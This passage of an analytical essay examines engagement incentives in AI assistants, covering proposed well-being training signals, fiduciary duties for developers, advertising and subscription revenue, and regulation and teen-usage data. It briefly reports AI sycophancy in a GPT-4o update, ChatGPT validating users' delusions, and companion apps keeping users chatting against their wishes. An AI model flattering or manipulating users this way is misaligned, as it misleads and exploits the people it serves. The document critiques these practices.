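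Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part. The third compares whole conversations using what users later report, such as how much they regret a decision. The first two are surrogates for real outcomes, so a model could learn to invite perspective-taking in every reply without helping anyone. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would need to validate the features against those outcomes.

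The most serious objection to training an assistant to improve users' lives is that it is paternalistic. People disagree about what makes a life go well, so the company must choose an answer. The assistant may then lecture or pressure people who only wanted help with a message. A company also knows little about any user's circumstances, and it could describe almost any product decision as good for the user.

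Anderson and colleagues reply that users can choose the target themselves. A user could ask the assistant to act as a *concierge*, which carries out requests, a *collaborator*, which thinks a problem through with her, or a *coach*, which challenges her. A coach that disagrees would briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch modes. They also argue that developers already make a choice when they train on immediate approval, because they treat the end of the turn as the right time to judge an answer.

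The reply is persuasive when someone sets a goal in advance. If a user asks an assistant to challenge her whenever she wants to message a former partner, an assistant that drafts the message without challenging her is ignoring her considered wishes. But she still has the right to overrule the coach when she is tempted. Anderson and colleagues reasonably keep that right, because removing it would make the mode more coercive, even though it would also make it more effective.

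Making the mode optional also limits who benefits. If people treat it as they treated Meta's setting for like counts, fewer than one in a hundred might turn it on, and those who most want flattery may be the least likely to. Turning it on for everyone would reach them but would again raise the objection that the mode is paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when they are formally free to choose, and say that auditors should examine those defaults and labels.

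Another objection is that long-term well-being is too hard to measure and that following people over time threatens their privacy. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, which providers would use first for evaluation and, only once validated, for training. The platforms' experience supports that order, because general measures of well-being rarely moved in their experiments. It also suggests starting with narrower outcomes. One platform found it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise general well-being. An assistant's operator might learn more by asking whether a user regrets a particular decision than by asking how satisfied she is with her life.

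## Revenue, duties and outside checks

An operator might survey its users carefully, find that a change leaves them worse off, and launch it anyway because it brings in more money. Better surveys would not prevent this, because the operator already knows how the change affects users.

One way to separate a measurement failure from a conflict of interest is to imagine giving the operator a perfect measure of whether users reached their goals. The operator had a measurement problem if it would then decide differently, and has a conflict of interest if it would decide the same way because it gains from doing so. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025 and withdrew its update within days of seeing the problem, so this looks mostly like a measurement failure. A companion app has a conflict of interest if its managers know that its replies to goodbyes keep people chatting against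 their wishes, and leave those replies in place to lengthen sessions.

### Care and loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes a similar distinction using the ethics and law of fiduciaries. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over important interests that another person cannot adequately protect. Lange argues that an assistant's developer can be in this position because it controls the assistant's training, memory and persona, while users cannot inspect those choices and come to rely on the assistant as they share information with it. Lange also requires that the developer has undertaken to act in the user's interest, since employers have power over their employees without being fiduciaries. On this account, a developer undertakes to do so by designing an assistant that seems attentive to the user and invites reliance.

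The duty of *care* requires a developer to inform itself and judge competently. A developer that could detect a harm building up over months of conversations but doesn't look breaches this duty, even if its decisions turn out well. The duty of *loyalty* forbids a developer from putting its own interests above the user's. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from is disloyal even if the investment succeeds.

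Lange applies these duties to metrics. Feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy, so relying on them at first raises only the duty of care. It can also raise the duty of loyalty if the developer knows how the ratings mislead and doesn't correct the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict directly. Operators have had less excuse for trusting ratings alone since OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update.

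For loyalty, Lange proposes four measures:

- Separate the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that control training, evaluation and other choices affecting users.
- Have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests, and document the reasons for any choice that puts engagement first.
- Keep records of why the company made each decision, so that outsiders can audit them.
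- Make identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

Care also requires outside review. A developer may claim that monitoring for slow harms would cost too much, so Lange wants reviewers to examine its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates. These reviewers should have no commercial relationship with the developer and be free to publish what they find. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly suggests that regulators could require independent audits of AI advertising and strict separation between the teams that optimise adverts and those that align the model.

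A weakness of separating teams is that somebody senior to both must decide when they disagree. Facebook's staff found ways to limit false content but still needed approval from managers who were protecting the engagement metric. Reviewers who can publish their findings seem more useful, because they are harder for those managers to ignore.

Lange also doubts that these measures are enough. Under fiduciary law, a fiduciary should eliminate a conflict of interest if possible, and otherwise neutralise it so that it doesn't affect their judgement. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must stop the activity. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but a developer that trains on engagement builds its commercial interest into the assistant's answers. Lange concludes that the four measures can work only if engineers learn to separate that interest from the answers.

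Lange's argument is a moral one about how developers should organise themselves, and courts need not accept it. Lange limits it to hosted assistants that people use over long periods, and accepts that a company might adopt the measures for show. Critics of broader proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries have warned that the label could displace stronger regulation.

The argument also limits what a developer may do for users' own good. Suppose a developer makes an established assistant challenge people more often, expecting engagement to fall but users to benefit. Lange thinks that doing this without users' authorisation breaches a further duty, *good faith*, even if the developer is right about the benefit. That favours settings users can choose, like the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose.

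### What each source of revenue rewards

How strong the conflict is depends partly on how the operator makes money.

| Source of revenue | Effect of an extra message | How the operator can gain without helping the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Adds a cost but no income | Keep people paying out of habit or dependence |
| Advertising | Adds a chance to show an advert | Prolong conversations or bring people back more often |
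| Usage fees | Adds tokens to the bill | Write longer answers or need more attempts |

Suppose each answer costs the operator 1 cent, and the traveller needs one answer from a good assistant or six from a poor one. On a flat subscription, the poor assistant costs the operator 5 cents more. If every answer carries an advert at $15 per thousand views, the lowest price in a leaked sales document described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, each advert earns 1.5 cents. The operator then makes half a cent from the good assistant and 3 cents from the poor one. If it instead charges users 2 cents per answer, it makes 1 cent from the good assistant and 6 cents from the poor one.

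Usage fees therefore create the largest incentive in this example, but the customer sees the bill. That customer is often a business, which can compare the cost of a finished task across suppliers. A free user spends only time and may not notice an extra five minutes.

Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for views or clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. When they pay by click, OpenAI earns nothing from an advert that nobody clicks, but it can also earn less when ChatGPT answers a question fully. For example, a traveller who gets a complete answer has less reason to click on an advert for a firm that handles flight claims.

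### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced tests of adverts on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive subscriptions would have none. OpenAI promised that adverts would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can also avoid adverts by accepting a lower daily allowance.

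The advertising business has grown quickly since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that it reaches 89 countries and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Advertising therefore brings in about 83 cents a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from an American who subscribes to Go for a year. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* gives a revenue target of $2.5 billion. OpenAI could reach it by raising prices, showing more adverts per conversation or getting people to use ChatGPT more, and only the last depends on engagement.

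OpenAI's executives have continued to defend the January principles. Benji Shomair, who runs monetisation, said in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that the principles still shape every product decision. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for adverts, said in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the company isn't using adverts to keep people on the platform longer. His statement is narrower than the January pledge because it covers only the adverts, not the assistant itself.

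OpenAI also selects adverts in a system separate from the one that writes answers. This helps stop an advertiser from influencing what the traveller reads about her refund, but it doesn't stop managers from favouring whichever version of ChatGPT people use more. The pledge mentions time but not messages or return visits, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it tracks return visits.

A column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged that OpenAI's promise about time spent would be harder to keep than its promises about adverts and personal data. Digiday notes that Facebook settled with regulators over its privacy promises in 2011, years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's record is a good reason to want outside checks, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

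Anthropic has rejected adverts in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separate adverts would give the company an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. The argument is sound, as the example above shows, though Anthropic benefits from the contrast with a competitor. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also opposes fostering excessive engagement or reliance against a person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about ..." is. These passages guide the model's behaviour and don't commit Anthropic's managers to any particular metric for choosing between models. The constitution also describes Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, so refusing adverts removes one conflict of interest but not those created by subscriptions and usage fees.

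Competition can put pressure on such promises even without adverts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over competitive pressure. OpenAI reportedly set an internal target of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. It could pursue this target without breaking a pledge about time, since someone who uses ChatGPT for ten seconds in a day counts the same as someone who uses it for three hours. If people used ChatGPT on three days a week on average, the target would be met if 15% of them came back on one more day each week.

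### Laws, an inquiry and a settlement

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Legislators dropped an earlier clause against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, so the enacted law leaves operators free to choose what they optimise.

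In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots. Its questions covered how the companies test for harm to children and make money from engagement. *챗GPT, 하루 메시지 6배↑…이달 말 미성년자 전용 출시*, a Korean news report by 박, mentions the inquiry as background to OpenAI's plans for a version of ChatGPT for minors. Such an order gives the regulator access to internal information about metrics but doesn't require companies to use particular ones.

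The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Under the settlement, Meta would pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of both platforms.

### OpenAI's figures on teenagers

OpenAI published its first report on teenage use in October 2026. According to The Indian Express's summary, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work.

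The average could include a few heavy users. If 98% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and 2% for four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes, and the heavy users would account for about a third of the total time. Chatbot use does vary widely. In a Pew Research survey of 1,458 American teenagers, covered in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 12% said they used chatbots several times a day and another 4% almost constantly.

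The figure on reminders has no comparison group. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), the reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, when many people would be about to stop anyway. If conversations at that point had ten minutes left on average, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, about 39% would end within five minutes without a reminder. If 48% ended in that time with a reminder, the reminder would have caused 9 percentage points of the 48. If the average time left were 30 minutes, about 15% would have ended anyway, and the reminder would have caused 33 points.

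OpenAI could test whether the reminder gets people to stop by showing it to one random group at 90 minutes and another at 120, then comparing how many in each group stop in the half-hour between. Both times are within California's three-hour limit. OpenAI should also compare the groups' total use that day, since someone who pauses for five minutes may then carry on for another hour.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) also reports that over 80% of the teenagers with sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. This offers little reassurance, because heavy users send so many messages that they can easily meet that threshold. If only 5% of a teenager's messages were about learning, a teenager who sent 32 messages would have an 81% chance of making at least one such request.

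None of these figures measures benefit. In fifteen minutes a teenager could come to understand a physics problem or just copy out the answer, and one who leaves after a reminder may or may not have finished her work. Researchers could ask teenagers directly, as the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital did in a survey of nearly 3,000 in three countries. The lab's *Recommendations for Industry* reports that a majority say chatbots help them understand material more deeply, but a substantial share, particularly in the United States, feel less creative when using AI. These are self-reports, but they are evidence of a possible drawback that can't be seen in minutes of use. OpenAI has announced three years of support for the lab, so the lab is less suitable as the kind of independent reviewer Lange describes.

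The day OpenAI's report came out, the non-profit Common Sense Media published its own test of ChatGPT for Teens, using more than a dozen accounts. It found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, yet none produced a timely alert. A test this small can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. An independent reviewer could settle much of the dispute by checking the activation times in OpenAI's logs.

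### Whether unhelped customers leave

Operators can reply, much as OpenAI did in August 2025, that their interests match the user's because a paying user who isn't helped will leave.

The argument works well for a company that pays for a coding assistant, tests its output and can switch to another supplier next month. Consumers can switch too. AdExchanger reports that after Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign mocking adverts in chatbots, daily downloads of Claude rose from 63,000 in January to about 225,000, and its daily users rose 11%. But these people were responding to marketing, and the figures don't show whether ChatGPT had failed them or if they stopped using it.

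Users have to notice a failure before they can leave over it. Suppose a more flattering version misleads 50 of every 1,000 subscribers, ten of them find out, and five of those cancel. If the pleasant tone also keeps ten subscribers who would otherwise have cancelled, the operator ends up with five more subscribers than it would have had, while 50 are worse off. Leaving also becomes harder as an assistant accumulates a person's history and preferences. Lange's argument starts from this kind of reliance.

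The user may also not be the one who pays. An employer can renew a contract because its staff use the assistant every day, without knowing whether their work has improved. A dissatisfied user on ChatGPT's free tier has no subscription to cancel, and OpenAI can still earn money by showing her adverts until she stops coming back.
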